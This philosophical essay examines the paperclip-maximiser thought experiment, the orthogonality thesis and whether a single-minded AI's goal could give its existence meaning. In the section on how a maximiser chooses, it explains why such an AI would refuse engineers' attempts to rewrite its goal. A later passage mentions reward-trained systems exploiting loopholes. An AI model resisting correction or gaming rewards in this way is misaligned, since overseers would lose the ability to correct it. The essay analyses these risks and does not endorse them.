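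We may not fully understand what a terrier finds in a bone under a hedge, but we can see that the dog is delighted, and we know what delight is. If a paperclip maker were delighted too, its delight would be worth something. But this would be a reason to value its experience, not the clips, and it would be just as delighted by clips it only thought it had made. To show that we are blind to the worth of the clips themselves, someone would have to give us at least a hint of what we are missing, and a coherent paperclip maker that wants clips for no further reason can't give us one.

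## What the paperclip maximiser shows about goals and meaning

So far we have assumed that the clip-maker understands its situation and loves its work, because the arguments depend on both. The AI safety writers who invented the clip-maker assumed only that it had a goal and great skill at achieving it. They weren't asking whether its existence had any meaning.

### Where the machine comes from

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned against picturing a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect vastly better than the best human minds in practically every field, as a very clever person. People rarely make willing slaves, but a superintelligence's highest goal might be to serve someone, and it might never want to rebel. Its goal might instead be "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it might resist every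 attempt to change that goal. If its programmers gave it this goal by mistake, it would turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom was arguing against the natural hope that a machine clever enough to do all this would also see that paperclips aren't worth it. Yudkowsky (1999) seems to have had a similar hope when he wrote to a mailing list that, with enough superintelligence, he and his correspondent would have arrived at "the same truth" whatever ideas they had started with. But if intelligence doesn't guarantee goals that we would endorse, designers have to get a machine's goals right at the start, because they can't count on it to correct them as it becomes cleverer.

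It isn't clear who first thought of the paperclip example. Editors of the LessWrong wiki originally credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally a message from Yudkowsky to the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips there in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, but Bostrom presumably wrote the paper some time before presenting it.

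The two men also had different mistakes in mind. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers design the goal badly. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case in which people give the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to us. The wiki's editors renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" to make this clearer. It fills the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Most people still talk about paperclips, and many call the machine Clippy, after the old Microsoft Office paperclip.

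It makes little difference here whether Clippy's goal came from a programmer's mistake or an accident inside the machine, because neither gives Clippy a reason to want paperclips.

### How a maximiser chooses

A paperclip maximiser takes whichever action has the highest expected number of paperclips. To find this number, it multiplies the number of clips in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. Suppose it has to choose between two machines for a day's production:

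- The old machine has a 90% chance of making 1,000 clips and otherwise makes none, so the expected number is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.
- The new machine has a 50% chance of making 2,000 clips and otherwise makes none, so the expected number is 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000.

Clippy chooses the new machine, although it is five times as likely as the old one to leave Clippy with nothing. A shopkeeper with a customer waiting might prefer the old machine, but only because he wants something besides paperclips.

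The calculation would stay the same if we replaced "clips" throughout with "staples" or "children vaccinated against measles". It has no step in which Clippy checks whether the things it counts are worth having. A more intelligent maximiser would estimate the probabilities better and might think of a third machine, but it would have no reason to add such a step.

This is also why a maximiser would usually keep its goal. Suppose engineers offer to rewrite Clippy so that it wants staples instead. If it refuses, it expects to make a million more clips. If it accepts, it expects to finish the 3,000 clips already on the production line and then make five million staples. It refuses because that means more clips. Clippy can predict that it would be just as devoted to staples after the change, but it has to decide before the change, when it places no value on staples. Bostrom similarly points out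 that a true friend wouldn't choose to become someone who wants to hurt you, because he wants to go on caring about you.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes some exceptions to the argument for keeping one's goal. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of honouring its promises so that others would trust it to keep its side of a bargain. People seem to change their goals more freely. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake once it arrives. Bostrom thinks that we often don't know precisely what our final goals are, and that we may not have a single highest goal, so the argument needn't apply to us.

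He also points out that a maximiser with a modest goal might still never stop working on it. A machine whose goal was to make only 32 paperclips could make them in a minute and then check the number forever, since each check would make it slightly more certain that there were 32.

### The orthogonality thesis and its critics

Bostrom's general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He writes "more or less any" instead of "any" to allow for possible exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent one that strongly wanted to be stupid might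 not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It leaves open whether some goals are irrational or wrong. Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit's man is irrational to ignore his future Tuesdays, since the man could still plan excellently. *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, which defends the thesis, compares it with Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but notes that "intelligence" and "final goals" are less evaluative terms than "reason" and "morality".

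Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence, but they object to how it is used to argue that a superintelligence could wipe us out. That argument usually also relies on the claim that machines may surpass us in general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and revise it. Suppose a machine can work out that it would win at Go by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

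Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that Clippy could reflect on its goal, but would judge it by the only standard it has, the number of clips. If it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it will ask whether adopting that goal would lead to more clips, and usually it wouldn't. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if Clippy dropped clips for something worthier, its goal all along had been to make clips only until something worthier came along.

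Clippy would abandon its goal if that were the best way to achieve it. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that orders Clippy to devote itself to ecosystems. If Clippy refuses, the machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If Clippy obeys, the machine will make and maintain a heap of a hundred thousand trillion paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. Clippy obeys because doing so leads to more paperclips.

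Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like Clippy's. The assumption would be doubtful if three controversial claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that such self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability it takes to grasp such truths fully. That seems possible, since successful swindlers are often very good at planning and seem untroubled by moral truths.

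Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, criticises the thesis for a different reason, arguing that nothing could be intelligent in the real world without a great many values. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, so an agent that tried to judge all of them by their effect on the number of clips would never finish. Animals avoid this problem because evolution gave them many separate values, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which direct their attention to what is relevant. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, avoid it because they have absorbed human values from their training texts. Heylighen is confident that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible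 would never propose using human flesh as a raw material.

But Heylighen's chess example undermines his argument. The best chess programs don't examine every sequence of moves either. They estimate which positions are promising, and they easily beat human champions while pursuing only the goal of winning. Clippy could similarly learn what tends to lead to more clips. It would have to pay attention to rust and bad weather, but it wouldn't have to care about them for their own sake. Heylighen can reply that the real world is much less predictable than chess, which may well make Clippy hard to build. He may also be right that a language model is unlikely to turn into Clippy. But neither point shows that Clippy is impossible, which he would need to show to refute Bostrom.

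### Two arguments that use Clippy

Clippy can be used to argue for opposite conclusions about meaning. Someone impressed by the orthogonality thesis might reason like this:

1. A highly intelligent agent could have making paperclips as its only final goal.
2. Having a final goal and achieving it is enough to give an agent's existence meaning.
3. So making paperclips could give Clippy's existence meaning.

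The orthogonality thesis doesn't support the second premise, which is easy to leave out when moving from the first premise to the conclusion. The thesis implies that an agent could have this goal, not that the agent would gain anything by achieving it. Someone who thinks paperclips are worthless can accept the thesis. People who worry about Clippy generally do think paperclips are worthless, or they wouldn't consider a universe full of them a disaster.

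Most subjectivists should reject the second premise too. They wanted to exclude the man who compulsively counts grass and hates it, even though he achieves what he is driven to do. Bostrom allows that the thesis might be true of systems so alien that they have nothing like our beliefs and desires. If an agent can have a final goal without having any attitudes, a view that bases meaning on the agent's attitudes can't imply that a final goal is enough for meaning.

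A subtler version of the argument starts from the idea that if even a superintelligence wouldn't notice that paperclips are worthless, there must be nothing to notice. Müller and Cannon consider whether defenders of the thesis could assume that any goal is as good as any other, which would explain why reflection can't improve a goal. They complain that nobody has stated or justified this assumption. Häggström, who is very sceptical about objective moral truths, denies that he needs it, and says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day.

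The subtler argument also fails because Clippy might notice worth and ignore it, just as a burglar can know the law and break it. But the thesis does deprive objectivists of some evidence they might have hoped for. If intelligent agents ended up with the same goals wherever they started, as Yudkowsky seems to have expected in 1999, this would suggest that they had discovered something. Without such convergence, objectivists have to rely on other arguments.

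An objectivist can use Clippy to argue in the other direction:

1. If subjectivism is true, getting what one values is enough to give one's life meaning.
2. Clippy values making paperclips, in the sense that subjectivists have in mind.
3. So if subjectivism is true, making paperclips gives Clippy's existence meaning.
4. That is absurd.
5. So subjectivism is false.

In this case, it is easy to overlook the premise that Clippy values making paperclips. If it seems absurd that making them could give Clippy's life meaning, we may be reacting to the harm Clippy does or imagining its world as duller than it would be. Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". An objectivist could agree but, as before, credit the engineering rather than the paperclips. We may also be picturing a machine to which nothing matters. If so, we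 aren't disagreeing with subjectivism, which doesn't claim that such a machine's life has meaning.

### Whether Clippy values anything

A spreadsheet could calculate whether Clippy should choose the old machine or the new one, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet values paperclips. Clippy is a far better planner, but it isn't obvious that being better at getting clips amounts to caring about them. Clippy is certainly disposed to make clips, but subjectivists need it to have something more, because the man who hates counting grass is also disposed to count it.

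Consciousness is an obvious candidate. Bostrom left open whether an artificial intellect would be conscious. In 2003 he mentioned its inner conscious life, "if it has one", and Müller and Cannon quote a later book in which he remains noncommittal. He didn't need to decide, because an unconscious Clippy would be just as dangerous, but subjectivists about meaning do. Hauskeller thinks that we find meaning only in how we experience our lives, so he would have to say that an unconscious Clippy's existence has no meaning.

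Frankfurt's view is harder to apply. He describes caring in terms of what a person wants and wants to want. A father under a general anaesthetic still cares about his daughter, so a person can care about something while unconscious. But the father will wake up, and it may be essential to his love that he can think about his daughter and be glad to see her. If he had never been conscious, it would be strange to say that she mattered to him. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, will reply that she mattered in the sense that she influenced everything he did. This dispute is much wider than the one about meaning, and we can't resolve it with the paperclip example.

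Even a conscious Clippy might not have any feelings about clips. If a warehouse containing a billion of them burned down, a collector would be distraught, but Clippy might just reduce its total and order more wire. Frankfurt thinks that love doesn't require strong feelings, and some very devoted people are hard to upset, but even they can usually be glad or sorry.

Heylighen argues that an agent must have something at stake to have feelings. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it will die, and its feelings reflect how events affect its chances of survival. A language model has no such process to protect, so he thinks it has "acquired preferences" from its training but lacks "inherent values". The same would presumably be true of a Clippy that ran on an ordinary computer.

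This may be a good explanation of why animals have feelings, and Heylighen doesn't claim that only living organisms could have them. It is less convincing as an account of what it takes to value something, because people value many things that do nothing for their survival, and a few die for them. Clippy would also have to look after itself, since it couldn't make paperclips if it broke. Heylighen thinks our values come from a drive to keep ourselves going, whereas Clippy would keep itself going only to make paperclips. But an agent can surely value something more than its own survival.

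Clippy even seems to have a categorical desire, since clips are its only reason to continue existing. Yet it would let us scrap it to install a replacement that made one per cent more clips. Some revolutionaries have been almost as willing to be replaced, so Clippy may still care about its cause. But its willingness suggests that it lacks a sense of itself as someone whose life is worth living, which Svensson requires.

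Müller and Cannon emphasised the ability to step back from a goal. Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, can do this in a way, and it nearly always decides to keep the goal. It can't be torn between clips and anything else, because it has no other final goal. Häggström sees this rigidity as a sign of resolve rather than stupidity. He thinks people's obsession with the meaning of life shows that we lack the clear insight Clippy has into its final goal. He says one of the closest human approximations to Clippy's wholeheartedness is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

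Frankfurt would ask whether the addict is glad to be an addict. He thinks that when we care about something, we want to go on wanting it. Clippy wants to go on wanting clips, but only because this leads to more clips, which is why it accepted the bargain over the mountain of paperclips. A mother might also take a drug that ended her love for her son if nothing else could save his life. But she would be giving up something else she cared about, loving him, while Clippy would give up nothing it cared about. So Clippy's attitude seems to lack part of what Frankfurt describes as caring. Bostrom notes that agents can have final goals about their own goals, so a designer could make Clippy want to be a lover of clips for its own sake, but this would just give Clippy a second final goal.

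Stepping back also seems to mean something different for Clippy than for us. When the grass-counter wonders whether to spend his life on lawns, he is asking whether the total matters, not whether giving up would reduce it. Clippy can understand the question of whether a total matters, but the answer doesn't affect what it does.

This makes it especially hard for Clippy to meet Calhoun's condition that an agent must judge that it has good reason to value its goal. Clippy might announce that making paperclips is good, but it may not mean by "good" what we mean. Häggström says that to a machine whose sole goal is winning games of Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing everyone didn't affect its results, such a machine would regard the statement that killing everyone has negative utility as false, and it would be too intelligent to believe it. If Clippy uses "good" in a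 similar way, its announcement means that making paperclips leads to more paperclips, which is true but isn't a reason to value them. We can imagine another clip-maker that does judge that it has good reason to value clips, but that judgement isn't part of Bostrom's story.

The objectivist's argument therefore faces a dilemma. If Clippy is only what Bostrom described, most subjectivists can deny that its existence has meaning, and so avoid the absurd conclusion. If Clippy is also conscious, grieves when a warehouse burns down, wants to be a lover of clips and thinks it has good reason to be one, subjectivists have to say that making clips gives its existence meaning. But this no longer sounds so absurd, because Clippy is now much more like the grass-counter. Objectivists may be right that the grass-counter's life lacks meaning, but then they can use his case to make their point and don't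 need Clippy.

### Present systems

It isn't known whether any present AI system has lasting goals of its own. Heylighen thinks that language models don't, and that their goals come from their users. He points out that a model does nothing between inputs, that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed once training ends, and that if it seems upset in a conversation, deleting the record removes every trace of this. But fixed weights could also make a goal last, since any preference from training is present in every conversation. Heylighen accepts that models have such preferences, so the question is whether any of them is a final goal. The developers' intentions can't settle this because, as Heylighen acknowledges, systems trained with rewards sometimes find loopholes that earn the reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story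 is about a machine that ends up with a goal nobody chose. Behaviour is hard to interpret too, since a system that makes paperclips because someone asked it to may look exactly like one that wants paperclips.

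## Whether a harmful goal can give meaning, and whether that matters to others

The grass-counter does not damage the lawn, but a machine that makes paperclips without limit would eventually take apart things that other people value. To see what difference this makes, imagine two conscious clip-makers, both devoted to clips in whatever way subjectivists require, and both making clips that nobody needs. One buys scrap metal and melts it down in its own yard. The other melts down hospitals, with the patients inside, for their steel.

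### Meaning in wicked lives

Many philosophers think that a wicked life can be meaningful, or hold theories that imply it. Landau (2011) discusses several of these philosophers in *Immorality and the Meaning of Life* before arguing against their views. Paul Edwards accepted that a convinced Nazi's life could have meaning even if most of what he did was extremely harmful. A. J. Ayer's conditions for a meaningful life were self-fulfilment, standing in one's society and historical influence, and a tyrant can have plenty of all three. John Kekes requires people to identify with what they do and to succeed at it, and he points out that countless dedicated mass murderers have done both.

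Landau borrows Kekes's example of Frank, a drunkard whose life has no direction until he joins the SS. Frank then has an ideal, a purpose, a sense of his own worth and a connection with something greater than himself. On these theories, joining the SS gives his life meaning. We can still condemn him and wish he had stayed a drunkard. We may even wish his life had been less meaningful, because he would have been less dedicated to killing people.

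Frankfurt also separates meaning from morality. The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love* quotes his remark that the function of love isn't to make people good but "just to make their lives meaningful". According to another review of the same book, he thinks that even a "dreadfully and irredeemably wicked" person can love. So if the clip-makers love clips in his sense, both their lives could have meaning. He would call a human a lunatic for caring more about clips than about hospitals full of people, but only by comparison with what humans can't help caring about. That standard doesn't apply to the clip-makers, because they aren't human.

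These philosophers are right that devotion and wickedness often go together. But it is Frank's dedication that we wish he had lacked. An objectivist can agree that he was very dedicated and that his life felt meaningful to him, and still deny that it had meaning.

Laurence Thomas (2005), in *Morality and a Meaningful Life*, thinks an evil person may be able to have a meaningful life, but that a decent person has a better chance of one. He says it would be very disturbing if people's chances improved as they became more immoral, and that if Hitler's life was meaningful, we want that to have been a fluke. For a subjectivist, the meaning in the hospital-melter's life isn't a fluke. Each hospital it destroys gives it more of what it loves, so its life keeps gaining meaning because of the harm it does.

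### Harm that cancels meaning

Landau argues that extreme immorality rules out meaning. He thinks a meaningful life must have enough worth overall, because people who believe their lives are meaningless usually believe they have lost, or never had, something of great worth. Morality affects how much worth a life has, so if Frank's crimes leave his life with very little worth, it can't be meaningful, however focused it was.

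People can still have meaningful lives without being saints. Mozart did little moral good, but his music was enough to make his life meaningful. Gauguin left his wife and five children with nothing to live on so that he could paint, and people disagree about whether his life was meaningful. Landau thinks that even Gauguin's admirers would judge a painter differently if he had to murder people to find inspiration.

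Kekes could object that Landau has made meaning a measure of everything good and bad in a life, when it was supposed to be one good among others. Landau accepts something like this, since he says meaningfulness is of a higher order than morality, knowledge or creativity. But happiness presumably adds to the overall worth of a life too, and most philosophers think a life can become happier without becoming more meaningful.

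The argument is also more convincing about whole lives than about their parts. Suppose a surgeon saves hundreds of patients and poisons his business partner. We may hesitate to call his life meaningful, but it would be odd to say that saving his patients was pointless.

Landau's argument makes little difference to the clip-makers. Objectivists believe that clips aren't worth enough to give a life meaning. If they're right, the hospital-melter's life had no meaning for the harm to cancel, so it is exactly as meaningless as the scrap-melter's. We can say that harm deprived the hospital-melter's life of meaning only if we accept that making clips gives meaning to the scrap-melter's life. Someone who otherwise agreed with the subjectivists could accept both claims by adding a moral condition to their theory, but then meaning would no longer depend only on the agent's own attitudes.

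### Meaning below zero

It seems wrong to give the two clip-makers the same score, and Landau has a similar worry about people. He compares Hitler with Bill, a 65-year-old beach bum who drinks beer, chases women and has done little harm and no good to anyone. Neither life is meaningful, but Landau thinks that saying only this misrepresents both men. He says Hitler's life had the opposite of meaning, just as a villain is worse than someone who merely isn't a hero, and that the scale of meaning should include negative numbers.

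The negative counterpart of meaning is now usually called anti-meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Metz had called it "anti-matter", and suggests gratuitous cruelty and destructiveness as examples. *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters* (2015), by Stephen Campbell and Sven Nyholm, introduced the current name and sketches four theories of anti-meaning to match four leading theories of meaning.

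Hauskeller (2016) explains the main argument for the idea in a blog post about their article. Suppose two women do the same amount of good, but one of them also does some evil. If her life seems less meaningful than the other woman's, the evil must have reduced its meaning, because the two lives would be equally meaningful if the evil had merely added none.

What counts as anti-meaning depends on what we think meaning is. If meaning comes from contributing to what is good, melting down hospitals to make paperclips gives a life strongly negative meaning, while melting down scrap gives it about none. But if meaning comes from achieving one's central goals, anti-meaning comes from failing to achieve them. An agent that melts down hospitals then gains meaning with every paperclip it makes, and loses meaning only when it fails to make them. So we can believe in anti-meaning without believing that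 harming others produces it.

Hauskeller doesn't believe in anti-meaning. He points out that nobody had a word for it before Campbell and Nyholm, which would be strange if it were a familiar part of life. This is a weak objection, since people had debts long before they had negative numbers. He also objects that the theory treats the meaning of a life as a running total. Someone slightly below zero could get back above it by working on a cure for cancer for a couple of hours a day for two weeks. And the members of the White Rose, who died for resisting the Nazis, might have had anti-meaningful lives because they failed. This would be absurd, but the fault lies with the theory that meaning is the achievement of goals.

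Campbell and Nyholm hope that the idea of anti-meaning will give people another reason to stop harming animals and the environment. Hauskeller finds it preposterous to expect that someone who doesn't mind causing harm will stop for fear of anti-meaning. He is probably right, but anti-meaning could exist without motivating anybody.

His best objection is that some scales stop at zero. A glass can be full or empty, but it can't be "anti-full". This fits Woodard's observation that, in ordinary thought, a life can't have less meaning than none. We also don't need negative meaning to explain the difference between Hitler and Bill, because we can say that neither life had any meaning and that Hitler was also monstrously evil.

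It is easier to accept that harm can subtract from existing meaning. Suppose a woman spends ten years building up a school and then burns it down out of spite. The fire seems to take away some of the meaning those years gave her life, and not only because arson is wrong. In a later chapter, *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life*, Nyholm and Campbell distinguish two formal interpretations of anti-meaning and discuss whether we need the notion.

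For an objectivist, though, the hospital-melter's life has no meaning for the harm to reduce. It can be less meaningful than the scrap-melter's only if meaning can be negative. If meaning can't be negative, the difference between them is the harm the hospital-melter does, which is enough to justify stopping it and leaving the scrap-melter alone.

### Whether its meaning gives us a reason

Suppose the subjectivists are right, and making clips gives both lives meaning. Does this give anyone else a reason to help the clip-makers, or at least to spare them?

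Frankfurt thinks that love creates reasons only for the lover. Other people may love things that require them to destroy what we love, without either side having made a mistake. In that case, Frankfurt says, there may be nothing to do except "to separate or to slug it out". We could therefore accept that the steel in a hospital matters a great deal to the paperclip maker and feel no obligation to let it have any of that steel.

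Others think that an agent's wanting something is in itself a reason for the rest of us to let the agent have it. The extreme version is preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about philosophy and AI, explains its appeal in *Being nicer than Clippy*. A person who suspects that her own values are an accident of her history may not like the idea of imposing them on the world, and a compromise between everyone's preferences can seem more objective.

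Carlsmith thinks that the pure version of this view founders on possible people, on paperclippers and especially on sadists. He only mentions these cases in the essay, but it isn't hard to see the problems they raise:

- **Possible people.** If we count the preferences of agents who will exist only if we create them, we could satisfy a vast number of preferences by building agents that each want one paperclip, and giving them one. This might be a better use of our time than helping anybody alive. If we don't count such preferences, it is hard to explain why we shouldn't create an agent whose every wish we know we will frustrate.
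- **Paperclippers.** A trillion clip-makers would outnumber us more than a hundred to one. If they all wanted the steel in our hospitals as much as we want to be treated in them, we would have to hand it over.
- **Sadists.** If enough people wanted to watch a man being tortured, their combined preferences would outweigh his, and it would be right to torture him.

A paperclip maker wants something pointless and may do terrible things to get it, but clips made from scrap would satisfy it just as well. A sadist's preference is wrong in a different way, because he wants the suffering itself and we can't satisfy him harmlessly.

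Carlsmith thinks other agents' preferences still give us a pro tanto reason, meaning one that has some weight but that other reasons can outweigh. He considers a man who wakes up in an alien civilisation and is strong enough to kill everyone in it. If the man is nice, he won't, in part simply because the aliens don't want to die. Carlsmith thinks we should also help such agents on their own terms when we would give up little by doing so.

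Carlsmith imagines a sect of law-abiding, kind and cooperative people who mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips, and who fill their gardens with boxes of them. He asks what makes these people importantly different from a neighbour who collects stamps or listens to noise music. He favours the liberal view that what they do with their own property is their business as long as they don't hurt anyone. He calls an objection to the boxes a "meddling" preference, meaning one about what others do in a space that is properly theirs.

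On this view, we should leave the scrap-melter alone and could perhaps give it our old bicycles. We may stop the hospital-melter by force, because it is attacking people and taking what belongs to them. But its wishes would still matter, so if we could stop it either by destroying it or by giving it a scrapyard, we would have a reason to give it the scrapyard.

The sect is a harder case if it becomes rich. Suppose its members legally gain control of most of the future's resources and turn them into clips, while everyone else keeps a very large garden. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different problem from murder, more like one country beating another to uninhabited land. That seems right, although the distinction depends on which resources belong to nobody, and he admits that ownership questions quickly become difficult.

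None of this depends on whether making clips gives anyone's life meaning. We should tolerate the stamp collector whether stamps are his life's work or a pastime. How much he cares does seem relevant, because the more he cares, the more he would lose if we stopped him. But an objectivist can accept that, as she could when the grass-counter lost his parks, and still deny that collecting stamps gives his life meaning.

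Carlsmith is also inclined to respect some agents that may not be conscious. He points out that aliens might have their own idea of which minds matter, and that it might not include us. But if an agent isn't conscious, it is less clear that frustrating its preferences wrongs anyone. He accepts that he would need to explain why a thermostat doesn't deserve the same respect, and tentatively suggests looking at how sophisticated an agent's thinking is.

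### A paperclipper or an empty universe

Someone could tolerate a clip-maker without being glad that it exists. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a LessWrong user called DataPacRat asked people to choose between two disasters. In one, everything alive dies except an intelligent machine that makes paperclips. In the other, the machine dies too. Everyone else is dead either way, so we can leave aside the harm the machine does to us.

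Many of the answers were about what might happen next. Some people preferred the empty universe because life might begin again if there were no machine to prevent it. One commenter preferred the machine because paperclips are a human invention, so it would be a kind of memorial to us. These are reasons to want or not want the machine around, but they don't show whether its own existence is worth anything. To judge that, we should compare it with a universe that will stay lifeless forever, as another commenter suggested.

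One participant thought the machine might do reasonably well on several theories of welfare, for quite different reasons, and that someone unsure which theory was true should therefore consider its existence better than nothing.

If welfare is pleasure, the machine's welfare depends on what, if anything, it feels. The participant noted that this could be good or bad, depending on which design made the most paperclips. A machine that was in agony whenever production slowed might make more than one that enjoyed its work, in which case an empty universe would be better than one containing the machine.

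If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, the machine seems to do very well, since it gets what it wants a trillion times. But another commenter pointed out that it may also want clips in places it can't reach. Suppose it makes a trillion clips and wants ten trillion more in those places. If each missing clip lowers its welfare as much as each finished clip raises it, its welfare ends up nine trillion below zero. A defender could say that an unsatisfied desire is bad for an agent only if the agent minds. This is plausible, but it makes welfare depend partly on feelings again.

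If some things are good for an agent whatever it wants, the machine will have a few of them, such as a great deal of knowledge about physics. But it won't have friendship or love, which are also on most lists of such goods, and it will value its knowledge only as a means to making more paperclips.

If achievement is good in itself, the machine may do best of all. One commenter chose it because it would have to solve many hard problems and would achieve things the commenter would like a descendant of humanity to achieve. As with golf, how much credit the machine deserves depends on whether difficult work can be a great achievement when its goal is worthless.

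One participant gave little weight to the machine's own satisfaction, saying that its life was not worth living and comparing it to a cow that wants to be eaten. Asked how to judge whether a life is worth living, this participant proposed asking whether they would enjoy living it, allowing only for changes to their mind that they would accept. Another replied that this was like refusing to buy vanilla ice cream for a friend because you prefer chocolate. The reply seems fair if the question is whether the machine's life is good for the machine, because the test shows only whether that life would be good for someone much like the first participant.

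Another commenter was tempted to choose the empty universe because, if one paperclipper is worth something, someone might argue that enough of them would be worth more than a small number of people. But we could give the machine some value and deny that such values add up in this way. It would be strange to deny that a contented creature's life had any value just to avoid that conclusion.

### Who the good is for

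People who disagree about the machine may be discussing any of three claims:

- Making paperclips gives meaning to the machine's life.
- The machine's life is good for the machine.
- The world is better for containing the machine.

Frankfurt thinks that by making people's lives meaningful, love also helps to make their lives good for them. But even if he is right, a machine could love clips and be in constant pain. A subjectivist could say that its life was full of meaning, while a hedonist would say that its life was bad for it. An objectivist could say that a cheerful scrap-melter's life may be very good for it without having any meaning. The philosopher Vitrano, whose article Oxford University Press summarises, asks why we should call a life meaningful instead of simply happy if the person only has to find it satisfying. If the scrap-melter is happy, we can say so and leave open whether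 its life has meaning.

A life can also be good for the one who lives it while making the world worse. Frank may have been better off in the SS than as a drunkard, at least in some ways, but the world was much worse for it. Some people also think the world can be better in a way that's good for nobody. A commenter in the forum debate described two lifeless planets, one with replicas of all our museums and libraries buried where nobody will ever find them. Another commenter would choose that planet if the choice were free, but wouldn't pay five dollars to do so.

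The three claims also differ in the reasons they give other people. If the machine's life is good for it, we have a reason not to end that life. If the world is better for containing such machines, we may have a reason to build one. If making clips gives the machine's life meaning, that doesn't seem to give us either reason, unless meaning is also good for the machine or for the world. We may have a reason to spare the machine even if all three claims are false. Carlsmith imagines the podcaster Lex Fridman waking up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclippers who never suffer, are hardly ever happy and spend everything they have on clips. Fridman would much prefer a world with more fun in it, and could easily take over. Carlsmith thinks Fridman should probably leave them mostly alone.
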